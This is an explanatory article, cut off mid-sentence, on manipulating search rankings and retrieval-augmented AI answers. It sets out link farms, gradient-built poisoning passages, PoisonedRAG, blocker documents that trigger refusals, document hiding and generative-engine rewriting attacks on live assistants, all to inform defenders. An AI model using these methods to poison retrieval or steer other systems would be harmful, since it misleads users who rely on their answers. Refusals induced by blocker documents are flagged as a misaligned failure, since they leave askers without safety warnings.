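# Manipulated search rankings and restricted retrieval

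## How search and retrieval systems choose what a reader sees

A search engine stores copies of many documents and, when someone types a question, returns the few that score highest as matches. Since about 2023, many services have added a step in which a language model reads the top-scoring documents and writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). AI search is RAG that uses documents from the open web and cites its sources in the answer. Examples include ChatGPT's search function, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

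Search and retrieval systems have to rank results because neither a reader nor a model can take in everything that matches a query. Ranking makes a high position valuable, and people have been manipulating rankings since the mid-1990s, mostly to sell things and sometimes to spread a political story. The harm may be only a bad purchase when someone is searching for headphones, but it can be much worse in medicine, finance, law and public information. Anyone who deploys a search system in those fields needs to know which parts of it outsiders can write to.

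A hypothetical medicines-information assistant, run by a health service and open to the public, replies to typed questions with a short answer and some links. It receives 10,000 questions a month. Of these, 9,500 concern prescription and pharmacy medicines, for which regulators publish detailed leaflets. The other 500 concern supplements, for which there is less official material, and the seller may have written most of what exists about a brand. One of those 500 questions might ask whether a herbal sleep capsule is safe to take with a blood thinner.

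### From page to answer

A search engine has to collect pages before anyone enters a query. According to Google's guide to how Search works, programs called crawlers find most pages by following links from known pages. The engine then analyses the text, groups near-identical pages, picks one to represent each group and stores it in an index. Google does not guarantee that a page will be indexed, and says it takes no payment for crawling or ranking.

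Anyone who can rent a web address can publish pages for search engines to index. A page must be in the index to appear in results, but being indexed only makes it eligible. Crawlers may be slow to find a new site, and an established one costs more to buy. An attacker can instead hack a site, post on a forum that crawlers already visit, or buy a lapsed address that once hosted a respectable site. Google's spam policies give the example of commercial medical products on a site that once belonged to a medical charity.

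The system then matches words. Its index lists the pages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. A simple scoring rule gives higher scores to pages that use the question's words often, especially when those words are rare elsewhere. The page's owner controls all of this text. Pages that match well become candidates, and at Google's scale there are still a huge number of them. Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search executive, described how Google narrows them in remarks reported by *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*: one phase leaves tens of thousands of pages, a set of signals cuts these to several hundred, and machine-learning models help to rank the rest.

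Links between pages are one of the signals search engines use to rank results. PageRank, the method Google launched with, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that attract links. Google's guide to its ranking systems still lists PageRank as a core system. The links are meant to come from other people, but an attacker can own the linking sites or pay for the links.

How much links count today is harder to establish. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, relayed passages from a September 2025 court opinion in the US antitrust case against Google. According to the opinion, PageRank is one component of a quality score, and most of the quality signal comes from the page itself. If that is right, most of the evidence for a page's score comes from its publisher, who has the strongest interest in a high score. According to the opinion, Google also uses data about its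 users at every stage from crawling to ranking, so clicks are another input that outsiders provide. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* cautions that such statements came from people outside Google and may not describe how the engine runs now.

Word matching fails when the question and the page use different words. A dense retriever deals with this by turning questions and passages into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and returning the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. Training places texts with similar meanings near each other, so a page about "anticoagulants" can match a question about "blood thinners". Google runs systems like this alongside its older ones, and in a small private RAG system the dense retriever is often the only search method. An attacker can exploit this method by writing a passage whose vector lies close to those of the questions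 they expect. Closeness measures similarity of topic, so a false passage about blood thinners can lie as near to a question as a true one.

A re-ranker, a second and slower model, then processes the question together with each remaining candidate and reorders the candidates. Only the top few go forward. If the medicines assistant passes five passages to its language model, a planted passage that climbs from sixtieth place to sixth is still left out of that search, but one that climbs from sixth to fifth reaches the model and displaces the passage that was fifth.

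Finally, the language model writes the answer. It receives the passages in the same stream of text as the question and the operator's instructions, so the attacker's wording can now influence which passage the answer relies on. The model also draws on what it learned in training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, tried to separate the two influences. They had GPT-4o rank items using retrieved snippets, then shuffled the snippets and had it rank the items again. Items moved an average of 2.30 places for well-known subjects such as family SUVs, and 4.15 for obscure ones such as family law firms in Toronto. Swapping two names throughout the snippets produced a similar gap, 2.60 places against 4.63.

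That experiment tested only GPT-4o, an old model, but the direction of the result makes sense. When a model has learned little about a subject in training, its answer depends more on the retrieved text. In this respect, most supplement brands are more like the Toronto law firms than the SUVs.

An operator who buys search from another company must also trust that company. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of attacks and defences. Two of the studies considered an attacker who can insert entries directly into the results, for instance through an advertising slot or a compromised search tool, but none considered an attacker who controls the search supplier.

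### A list of links and a single answer

When a search engine returns a list of links, it sets the order, but the reader still does some of the choosing. They can see that one result is a hospital, two are shops and the rest are unfamiliar blogs, and that mix is itself a warning. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a change from navigation to synthesis, in which the reader gets one answer in one voice. The system has already compared the sources, and the reader can no longer see the odd mix of results in which a source appeared.

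A good answer could restore the warning in words, but in tests by Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, 2026), chatbots attached one to only 26.8% of the planted material that they cited or used. Citations give the reader something to check, but even an accurate one may lead to a planted page. Luo and colleagues also point to a 2023 measurement, now old, in which the cited pages fully supported only about half the sentences in AI search answers.

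AI answers draw on sites outside the list of search results that the reader would otherwise have seen. Chen and colleagues put 1,000 consumer questions like "best laptops" to Google and to four AI systems, and compared the sites each answer cited with those in Google's top ten. Average overlap ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They calculated overlap by dividing the number of shared sites by the number of sites in either set, which can give a low score even when every cited site is in Google's list. An answer that cited five of ten sites in that list, and no others, would score only 50%. Still, for more than half the questions, GPT-4o cited no site in Google's top ten.

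Part of the explanation is probably that AI search often runs more queries than the user entered. Google's advice to website owners calls this query fan-out: when someone asks how to fix a weedy lawn, the system also searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Google's *AI features and your website* presents the wider set of supporting links as a benefit. Fan-out also gives an attacker more targets, since a page can reach the model by ranking well for one of the extra queries, where competition may be weaker. Other systems stay closer to the ordinary search results. The Russian engine Yandex appears to write its summaries from its own top five results, according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026).

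The comparison partly favors AI search. On 300 consumer-electronics questions, Chen and colleagues found that 34% of Google's sources were social or community pages, where ordinary account holders can write, compared with 8% for GPT-4o and 1% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. An operator cannot tell from a suspicious page's Google rank whether an AI system will read the page.

### Closed collections, live search and research agents

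How much a stranger can influence the results depends heavily on what the system searches. The most exposed of the designs below is the deep-research agent, an AI system that plans and runs many searches and writes a cited report.

| Setting | Who can write to it | Searches per question | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed document collection | The operator, its suppliers, anyone with upload rights | Usually one | Short answer |
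| Live AI search | Anyone who can publish or post on the web | One to several | Short answer with citations |
| Deep-research agent | Anyone who can publish or post, plus authors of any private files it reads | Tens to hundreds | Long report with citations |

If the medicines assistant searches the live web, the seller of the sleep capsule can reach it by publishing a page. If it searches only regulators' leaflets and the health service's own pages, the seller can't add material directly and would need a careless upload, a compromised supplier or an insider.

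Luo and colleagues divide a research agent's work into retrieval, planning, weighing evidence and writing the report. The agent runs many searches, and its planning depends on what it has already read. Many rounds of searching reduce the influence of a single planted page, because other pages contradict or outnumber it. But if the agent reads that page early and picks up a term or a criterion from it, it then searches for more of the same. The finished report may then contain one bad conclusion among dozens of sound citations, and few readers check every citation.

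Attackers may find it easier to edit an existing page than to publish a new one. A new page has to build up its search rank, while a comment added to a forum thread that agents already retrieve shares the thread's rank, and a filter against new websites will not catch it. Researchers have studied this kind of attack less. About two-thirds of the studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed assume an attacker with their own pages, and only three consider one who edits someone else's.

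### What counts as manipulation

Many efforts to rank well are harmless or useful. Google encourages search engine optimisation such as a hospital putting its interaction warnings under a plain heading, on a page that crawlers can read. Web spam means pages or links made to raise a ranking by deceiving the search engine. Google's spam policies list hidden text, links bought for rank, and cloaking, which is showing the crawler one page and the visitor another. In May 2026 Google clarified that these policies also cover its AI answers. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the clarification added no new rules.

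Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is writing or placing content so that AI systems cite or recommend it, and it can be honest or deceptive. Corpus poisoning is adding documents to a searched collection so that the system retrieves them for questions the attacker has chosen. Indirect prompt injection is planting instructions, often hidden from people, in a document that a model will read, in the hope that the model follows them as if they came from its user.

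Spam, generative engine optimization (GEO), poisoning and injection are poor categories for sorting incidents because each is defined by a different feature. Spam is defined by deceit, GEO by the intended audience, poisoning by where the text is planted, and injection by the form the text takes. A page at a defunct charity's former web address, written for chatbots to quote and containing a hidden command, would fit all four. It is more useful for operators to ask what a given defence looks for and whether the planted text has to contain it.

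A page can make an assistant's answer worse without containing a false statement or a hidden instruction. Suppose the capsule's seller publishes a page that accurately lists the ingredients, the dose and the results of a small trial in which people slept longer, but doesn't mention blood thinners. The page ranks fifth and pushes the pharmacist's page, which has the interaction warning, down to sixth. The assistant reads only the top five results, so its answer omits the warning. A fact-checker and a filter for hidden instructions would both pass the seller's page, because the harm comes from which true sentences the model reads.

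This worry has some experimental support. Luo and colleagues cite a study, Lazy Grounding, in which accurate but distracting evidence lowered the accuracy of search agents by 5.9 percentage points on average. They conclude that securing these agents depends more on judging evidence than on separating instructions from data. That seems right, and it is a problem for operators because software can detect a command far more easily than an omission. Intent is also a weak test, because the seller may have intended only ordinary marketing.

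### Data voids

A ranking system puts some result first even when no good one exists. A data void is a question on which little reliable material exists. An attacker has little competition there, so a few pages can dominate the results.

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described five ways people exploit voids in web search, which Guerra and colleagues adapt to chatbots. In the first, news breaks and speculation appears before reporting does. In the second, someone coins a term and writes the only pages that use it. In the third, institutions drop a term that the public still searches for. In the fourth, two wordings for the same subject lead to separate sets of pages, as searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in 2018. In the fifth, a question is so loaded that respectable sources have never answered it in those words.

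Coining a new term works very well for marketing supplements. Guerra and colleagues imagine a product called Ulvexa, a name nobody had used before its seller. The seller praises it in a parents' forum and urges people to look it up. A parent then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for a child, and every page the chatbot can find comes from the seller.

To test this, the team built 56 voids, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses. Every prompt contained the words or framing that the attacker wanted people to use. None asked a general question, such as which supplements are safe for children, so 31% is not an estimate of the rate for everyday questions.

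Voids may also explain some cases that look like mass propaganda. Guerra and colleagues cite work by Alyukov and others, who connected the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to a shortage of other material rather than a flood of propaganda. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) sets out to examine a related concern, that AI search fills such gaps with pages written by other AI systems. These pages cost almost nothing to produce, and the people who publish them need not mean any harm.

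This makes a single overall error rate a bad guide for the medicines assistant. If planted content reached one in a hundred supplement questions and no others, it would affect five answers a month. That is 0.05% of all 10,000 questions, which a monthly quality report could round down to zero.

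## How links, keywords and embeddings are gamed

Search engines have always ranked pages partly on evidence that the pages' own publishers supply, starting with the words on the page. In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2004), the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina catalogued the early tricks for manipulating rankings. When they searched for "kaiser pharmacy" on a major search engine in March 2004, seven of the top ten results were unrelated to the pharmacies of Kaiser Permanente, an American health system. The first result led to sellers of diet drugs.

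Keyword stuffing means filling a page with the words people search for. In the simple scoring rule that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe, a word's score is its share of the page's text multiplied by its rarity across the collection. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, and 4 of the 40 pages in the collection contain it, the score is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Adding "apple" ten more times brings it to 16 of 40 words and doubles the score to 4. Modern scoring rules add little to the score for the tenth repetition, so this no longer raises a page's rank much. A spammer can also put thousands of different words on one page, hoping to match rare queries. If only two or three pages contain a term, even a poor match reaches the top results.

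A doorway page ranks for one search phrase and sends the visitor on to another page. The seller of the sleep capsule might publish one for night-shift nurses and another for new parents, both leading to the same shop. A cloaked page shows the search engine's crawler different content from what visitors see. The server often recognises the crawler by its network address. Both tricks could also be used on AI search. The model reads the doorway page itself, so the seller doesn't need to forward anyone. A site could also show its sales pitch to an AI system's crawler and something harmless to the reader who later checks the citation.

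### PageRank and the link farm

By 1999, search optimisers were faking links, which were supposed to be harder to fake than words. They built link farms, groups of sites that exist to link to one another, to keep their pages in the main index of the search engine Inktomi. PageRank made crude farms less useful because a link from an unimportant page carries little weight, but a farm can make up for this with many links.

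PageRank models a person who surfs the web at random. On each page, the surfer follows one of the links with probability c, called the damping factor and usually set near 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random from all N pages on the web. A page's rank is the share of time the surfer spends there. Every page, including each page in a link farm, therefore receives (1−c)/N from the random jumps, even if nobody links to it.

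Suppose a spammer owns a target page and M farm pages. Each farm page links only to the target, and the target links back to every farm page. Links from outside the farm deliver an amount of rank λ to the target, counted after damping. If t is the target's rank and f is the rank of each farm page, then:

f = (1−c)/N + ct/M

t = λ + cMf + (1−c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for t gives:

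t = λ/(1−c²) + (cM+1)/((1+c)N)

For a farm of 1,000 pages in a web of a million, with c = 0.85 and no links from outside the farm, the second term is 851/1.85 divided by N, or about 460/N. An average page has rank 1/N, so the target's rank is about 460 times the average.

The target's links back to the farm multiply its rank by 1/(1−c²), or about 3.6, because a surfer who leaves the target lands on a farm page and soon returns. If the target had no outgoing links, its rank would be about 128/N.

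However, the farm creates no rank of its own. Its 1,001 pages together hold 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages, but their links concentrate 46% of that on the page the spammer wants people to find. Each extra farm page adds a little under half an average page's rank to that page, whatever the size of the web, because N cancels out.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher PageRank. (They count λ before damping, so their first term has an extra c.) They also analyzed what happens when spammers cooperate. If two spammers own 1,000 farm pages each and link their targets to each other instead of back to the farms, each target's PageRank rises from 460 to 851 times the average, by their formula. The total PageRank is unchanged, but less of it goes to the farm pages, which the spammers don't need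 to rank.

Links from respected pages raise a target's rank far more than links from farm pages. Suppose a page with 1,000 times the average rank has ten outgoing links, one of which points to the target. That link contributes 85/N after damping, where N is the total number of ranked pages, and the farm amplifies this to about 306/N. The spammer would need 667 more farm pages to get the same gain. This explains why spammers buy links and lapsed domains, and why they post links in directories and on unmoderated message boards.

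None of this predicts a position in today's results. The average page is a weak competitor, and a health service's page on drug interactions may have a much higher rank than any link farm can produce. Search engines also look for groups of pages that all link to the same page. Farms work because the formula gives every page some rank just for existing. TrustRank, a later variant, limits that allowance to pages that people have vetted.

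### Passages built for dense retrievers

A private RAG system usually has no links to count. If it relies on a dense retriever, an attacker works on the text alone, looking for one passage whose vector is close to those of many questions, including questions the attacker has never seen.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, stated this as an optimisation problem. The attacker gathers n sample questions, q₁ to qₙ, and looks for the passage a that maximises the average similarity:

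(1/n) × [E(q₁)·E(a) + … + E(qₙ)·E(a)]

E turns a text into its vector (some retrievers use separate versions for questions and passages), and the dot is the inner product, the retriever's measure of closeness. The average equals the inner product of E(a) with the mean of the question vectors, so the attacker optimizes the passage against a single vector. One passage can't be close to questions on every subject, so the team sorted the sample questions into clusters of similar ones and built a passage for each.

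An attacker can't try every possible passage, because a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10¹³⁵ texts of 30 tokens (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*). An attacker with a copy of the retriever can instead use the model's gradient, which measures how the similarity would change if the internal representation of one token shifted slightly. From this, the attacker estimates which substitutions would help most, tests the promising ones and keeps the best. Zhong and colleagues ran 5,000 such steps for each 50-token passage. Su and colleagues found that the gradient picked out the best substitution only 9% of the time, but the attacker can make up for these rough estimates by testing many candidates.

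The table gives Zhong and colleagues' results on Natural Questions, a question set paired with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Each figure is the share of unseen questions for which at least one planted passage ranked in the top 20.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, after further training on web searches | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
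| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

The original Contriever, which was trained without labelled pairs of questions and answers, was by far the most vulnerable retriever. The others were more resistant, but with 500 planted passages, under 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on more than half the questions against each of them. Against the original Contriever, passages built from general questions also worked in other fields. When 50 were planted, at least one reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection and 90.0% in a collection of COVID-19 research.

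These numbers are dated, and the attack had large limits even in 2023. The attacker needed the exact retriever. Passages built for one version of Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the other and failed completely against unrelated models. Against ordinary keyword ranking, the success rate was 0%. The passages also looked like nonsense, which makes simple filters possible. Planting a readable message this way is harder but possible. When the team fixed a conspiracy-theory slogan at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest, ten passages still reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions on Contriever.

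Attackers who need the exact retriever may often be able to get it, because many operators use models that anyone can download. For example, NVIDIA's ChatRTX, a tool for asking questions about one's own documents, uses a public retriever by default.

Su and colleagues improved the search by considering substitutions at every position in the passage, where the older method picked one position at random. A single passage then reached ANCE's top 20 for 80.92% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 1.0% in the table. Most of the difference probably comes from the smaller collection. Su and colleagues tested on a random sample of 10,000 passages, and in the same test the older method also succeeded on roughly two-thirds of the queries. A small collection is not necessarily safe, because fewer genuine passages compete for the top places and one planted passage can rank highly for many queries.

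Later work tried to attack retrievers without needing a copy of them. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) exploits two weaknesses of dense retrievers: changing the order of a sentence's words barely affects its similarity score, and a few informative words account for most of that score. The method generates random passages that favour informative words and scores each by its closeness to the centre of a cluster of questions. It then mixes and mutates the best passages over many generations. The attacker needs the retriever's similarity scores but not its gradients.

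The new method's main advantage over the gradient method was speed, despite the claim that its success was comparable or better. It ran 6.5 to 9.3 times faster. With 50 planted passages, it put at least one in the top 20 results for 5.2% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 9.6% for the gradient method. In a medical collection, the figures were 44.3% and 71.2%. The new method did better on only one of four datasets, and there the team had to build and test its passages on the same questions. Passages built for one dataset almost never worked on another, so an attacker using this method still needs a good idea of what users will ask.

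*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who knows neither the retriever nor the users' questions, and who tries to hide an existing document instead of promoting a new one. The attacker adds ten tokens to the end of the document, as a person might in a comment or a wiki edit. To choose the tokens, the method first uses a language model to guess some likely questions. It then adjusts the tokens to move the document away from the questions, while adjusting the questions to move them back toward the document. The whole process runs on a stand-in model and takes about 23 seconds per document.

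On six of seven retrievers, the method lowered the share of relevant documents that reached the top 25 by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. For Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six, the average share fell from 35.8% to 28.5%. The share hardly changed for the seventh, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Reversing the method to promote a document barely worked. In a small test, it raised how often an unrelated document appeared in the top 50 from 0.23% to 0.60%.

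So an attacker who knows very little can, for now, do more to hide a document than to promote one. For the medicines assistant, losing the page with the interaction warning could be as harmful as gaining a false page. The loss would also be harder to notice, because most checks for planted content look only at the passages the system retrieved. A re-ranker can't restore a document the first stage has already dropped.

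### PoisonedRAG and blocker documents

Getting a passage retrieved doesn't guarantee that it changes the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that a planted text must meet. It must be among the passages retrieved for the chosen question (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the language model to give the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition).

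Getting a false passage retrieved and getting the model to give the attacker's answer can be conflicting goals. A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a persuasive false passage may use different words from the question and never be retrieved. The team solved this by writing two parts and joining them. A language model drafts a false passage of about 30 words, and the attacker checks that a model given only that passage produces the chosen answer. This usually took one to three attempts. The attacker then adds text in front of the passage to get it retrieved. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can produce this text through gradient-guided substitution, and one who doesn't can use the question.

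The team chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, whose collections held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the simple version of the attack produced the attacker's answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. With GPT-4, the rates were 97%, 93% and 92%.

A comparison on Natural Questions demonstrates why both conditions matter.

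| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Share of answers the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Gradient-built passage, as in Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
| Command to give the chosen answer | 73% | 62% |
| False passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question plus false passage | 96% | 97% |

The earlier results look less serious beside the second row, where gradient-built passages took nearly every place but changed almost no answers. The fourth row is more worrying, because a false passage with no retrieval trick still changed 69% of the answers, and all of them on HotpotQA, another of the datasets. Ordinary misinformation on the right subject can satisfy both conditions by accident.

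The attacker doesn't need to predict a question's exact wording either. When the team reworded the questions before searching, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. Keyword ranking may offer little protection here, because a text that opens with the user's question closely matches its keywords. Keyword ranking did defeat the passages that Zhong and colleagues aimed at many questions at once.

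The 97% success rate is still likely to be much higher than an attacker would achieve in ordinary use. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so the model usually had almost nothing else to read. When the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted, the extra passages were genuine and the attack succeeded less often. More elaborate systems also resisted the attack somewhat better. On Natural Questions, two designs that assess the retrieved text before using it gave the attacker's answer 77% and 78% of the time, and a simple search agent did so 72% of the time. All the language models in these tests are now several generations old. A current model may be better at rejecting a false claim about a famous company, though perhaps not about an obscure supplement brand.

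Attackers may also need fewer than five texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack that plants only one text per question, which is easier to place and harder to spot than five, and reports better results than existing attacks on several datasets.

An attacker who wants the system to give no answer, rather than a false one, can plant a blocker document, a text that makes the system decline to answer a question. It has to meet the same retrieval condition as a text planted to produce a false answer. It might claim that the available information is unreliable or that answering would be unsafe. A company could use one to prevent the system from answering questions about a product recall.

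Cautious systems may be especially easy to block. The operator of a medicines assistant will sensibly instruct it to refuse when the evidence is poor or the sources conflict, and a blocker document imitates those conditions. The refusal then looks like good behaviour. An operator who counts only wrong answers would record an improvement, while the person asking about the blood thinner would go without the warning. The operator would have to track refusals by subject to notice the problem.

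### When can the attacker write to the collection?

The high success rates in this research apply once the planted text is in the collection. Zou and colleagues tested a Wikipedia-based chatbot, and the simple version of their attack produced the chosen answer for 94% to 100% of the questions. But the team added its texts directly to the chatbot's copy of Wikipedia, which dated from December 2018 and held 21 million genuine texts. The experiment therefore didn't test whether Wikipedia's editors would have let the planted texts stay.

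In 2004, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divided the web into pages that a spammer owns, pages that belong to others but accept some outside text, and pages that the spammer can't change. The same page may be open to one attacker and closed to another, so an operator has to ask who can add to or change each source in the collection.

Anyone can publish on the open web, but a page must then be indexed and ranked before it can be retrieved. The laboratory attacks leave out that stage, so their planted texts compete only on similarity to the question. The pages that Guerra and colleagues planted in data voids did have to be indexed and ranked, and they appeared in 31% of responses, even with little competition. This isn't directly comparable with the 97% in PoisonedRAG, but it gives some idea of how much indexing and ranking can reduce an attacker's success. The American radio programme Marketplace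 reported in October 2026 that a researcher had invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. That confirms that outsiders can influence live answers, but one case doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

Sites that accept contributions are harder to judge, because an attacker can post on Reddit or edit Wikipedia, but moderators may remove the text within minutes. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That is more than enough for their attack, which needs only a few short texts, provided that some of the editable pages are suitable. Hiding a document takes more specific access, because the attacker in the study by Li and colleagues must be able to add text to that document. An attacker could do this on a pharmacist's page with an open comment section, if the system stores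 the comments along with the article, but normally could not do it to a regulator's leaflet.

A closed collection keeps out most strangers' text, but not text that is added automatically. If a company indexes its customer emails, support tickets or product reviews for staff to search, anyone who can submit one can add text to the collection. If a health service automatically copies a partner's web pages every night, anyone who can change those pages can do the same. The medicines assistant could search only approved sources and still retrieve text written by the capsule's seller, if one of those sources published the seller's product descriptions without checking them.

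A system that searches the live web stops finding a planted page once the site removes it and the search index updates, but a system with its own stored copy keeps the page until someone refreshes or deletes that copy. A false edit that was live for twenty minutes could therefore influence answers for months if the operator copied the site during that time.

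## How page wording sways language models that rank and summarise

Once a language model receives a page, the page's wording affects how much of it the model uses, from none to a great deal. The attackers in PoisonedRAG relied on false statements at this stage, but a writer can also influence the model by arranging true statements well.

A language model computes each word of its output from its whole input, with no separate step for scoring relevance. A page's tone, layout and position in the list enter the same calculation as its content, so any of them can change the ranking or summary.

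*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that relevance and order have the best-supported effects. In one experiment, with 252,000 trials on six models, these two factors had the most influence on which source a model cited first. Recent dates and explicit prices also helped, while formatting alone did little. In another experiment, models given conflicting pages favoured the one that addressed the question most directly, often over pages with scientific references or a neutral tone. A model might therefore favour a seller's page headed "Can I take this capsule with a blood thinner?" over a pharmacist's careful page about herbal interactions in general.

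### The experiment behind the 40% figure

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term generative engine optimisation. They collected 10,000 questions and stored the top five Google results for each. GPT-3.5-turbo answered each of the 1,000 test questions from its five pages. The team then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again. Some rewrites added quotations, statistics, citations or keywords from the question. Others made the tone more authoritative, simplified or smoothed the prose, or added technical or unusual words.

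To measure visibility, the team counted the words in the sentences that cited each page and gave early sentences more weight. If a sentence has w words and is number p of the n sentences in the answer, its weight is:

w × e^(−p/n)

A page's visibility is its share of the total weight. If an answer has four sentences of equal length and each cites a different page, each page supports a quarter of the words, but the page cited first scores 35% and the page cited last scores 17%. The team also had GPT-3.5 judge how prominent and influential each citation seemed.

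Before rewriting, the chosen page had an average share of 19.3%, close to an equal split among five sources. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41% and the basis for the often repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Statistics raised the share to 25.2%, smoother prose to 24.7% and citations to 24.6%. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%, which the team didn't consider a significant improvement, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

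Nothing in the experiment ensured that the added facts were true. In one published example, the rewrite added an unsourced claim of a "70% increase in robotic involvement" over a decade, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked lowest gained the most visibility. Adding citations raised the fifth-ranked page's visibility by 115.1% and cut the first-ranked page's by 30.3%. They welcomed this as help for small publishers that can't compete on links. The same effect would help the capsule's seller just as much, at the expense of whichever hospital ranked first.

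The 41% refers to a page's share of an answer after the model has received the page. It doesn't mean that 41% more people will see the page or that a search engine will find it more often. The team also tried 200 questions on Perplexity, a live service, where the position-weighted measure rose by up to 22%. But they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity's search couldn't leave them out.

### Putting the search stage back

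Most GEO research still gives the model a fixed set of pages for each question, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). Even with fixed pages, the early rewriting methods have performed poorly. Martinez reports on C-SEO Bench, a 2025 test with about 1,900 questions in six subject areas. Only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject produced a significant gain, and none of the three involved answering questions. Gains also shrank as more publishers used the same methods, as one would expect when they compete for shares of one answer.

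A rewrite can also make a page harder to find. For a live service, the chance that an answer cites a page is the product of three chances: that the service searches the web, that the search returns the page, and that the model then cites it. Suppose the service always searches, and a rewrite raises the chance of citation after retrieval from 30% to 36% but lowers the chance of retrieval from 50% to 40%. The overall chance of citation falls from 15% to 14.4%, but an experiment that starts with the page already in the model's input would show a gain of one-fifth.

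SAGEO Arena, another test that Martinez describes, found losses of this kind. It ran 2,700 questions against 171,003 documents, with retrieval and re-ranking included. Rewriting only the body text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20, 16% less likely to stay in the top ten after re-ranking, and 6% less likely to be cited in the answer.

A publisher who asks a live service the same question twice may also see different sources. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that the pages ChatGPT considered varied substantially between runs, and that it didn't always cite the pages it retrieved. One successful test of a rewritten page is therefore weak evidence that the rewrite worked.

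### From rewriting to attack

The rewrites in the founding experiment were guesses about what a model would favour. In 2024, researchers began searching systematically for effective wording and testing it on products people used.

Kumar and Lakkaraju added a string of tokens to a product's description in a fictitious catalogue. They chose the string using the ranking model's gradients, much as Zhong and colleagues had done with retrievers, so they too needed a copy of the model.

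Pfrommer and colleagues' attack needs only the target system's replies. One language model proposes text to add to a page, the target system ranks the page, and the attacker keeps and develops the most successful versions in a branching search. According to Martinez, this raised a page by about three places on one of Perplexity's models. Pfrommer's team supplied the page addresses, so the test skipped retrieval.

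Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked the live versions of Bing and Perplexity. They published web pages containing handwritten text meant to make the assistant prefer one product to its competitors, a technique they called preference manipulation. Martinez reports that it raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The technique also affected which plugins, or add-on tools, an assistant chose to call. Claude 3 Opus normally chose a news plugin that claimed to balance several providers, but a single provider could use the technique to override that choice.

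All these success rates are out of date, because the models are several generations old and Bing and Perplexity have changed since. The experiments did show that page text could steer commercial assistants, and they prompted most of the newer work.

### The sellers' dilemma

In the same study of Bing and Perplexity, the team varied how many of four competing products' pages carried an attack. Each seller had a reason to attack, but when many did, all the products ranked lower in the results. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all do worse than if everyone had held back.

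In an invented example, two supplement sellers each earn 10 a month when neither attacks. If only one attacks, it takes 2 from its rival, so it earns 12 and the rival earns 8. If both attack, the transfers cancel out, but buyers lose some trust in the assistant and each seller earns 9.5. Each seller therefore earns more by attacking, whether its rival attacks (9.5 against 8) or not (12 against 10), though both would be better off if neither did.

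Sellers who compete repeatedly might refrain from attacks for fear that rivals will retaliate. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, modelled this as an infinitely repeated game and concluded that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to attack.

The invented figures suggest one way this could happen. Suppose a seller who attacks earns 12 for one month and 9.5 in every later month, because the rival retaliates for good. Staying honest pays if the seller values next month's income, relative to this month's, at no less than:

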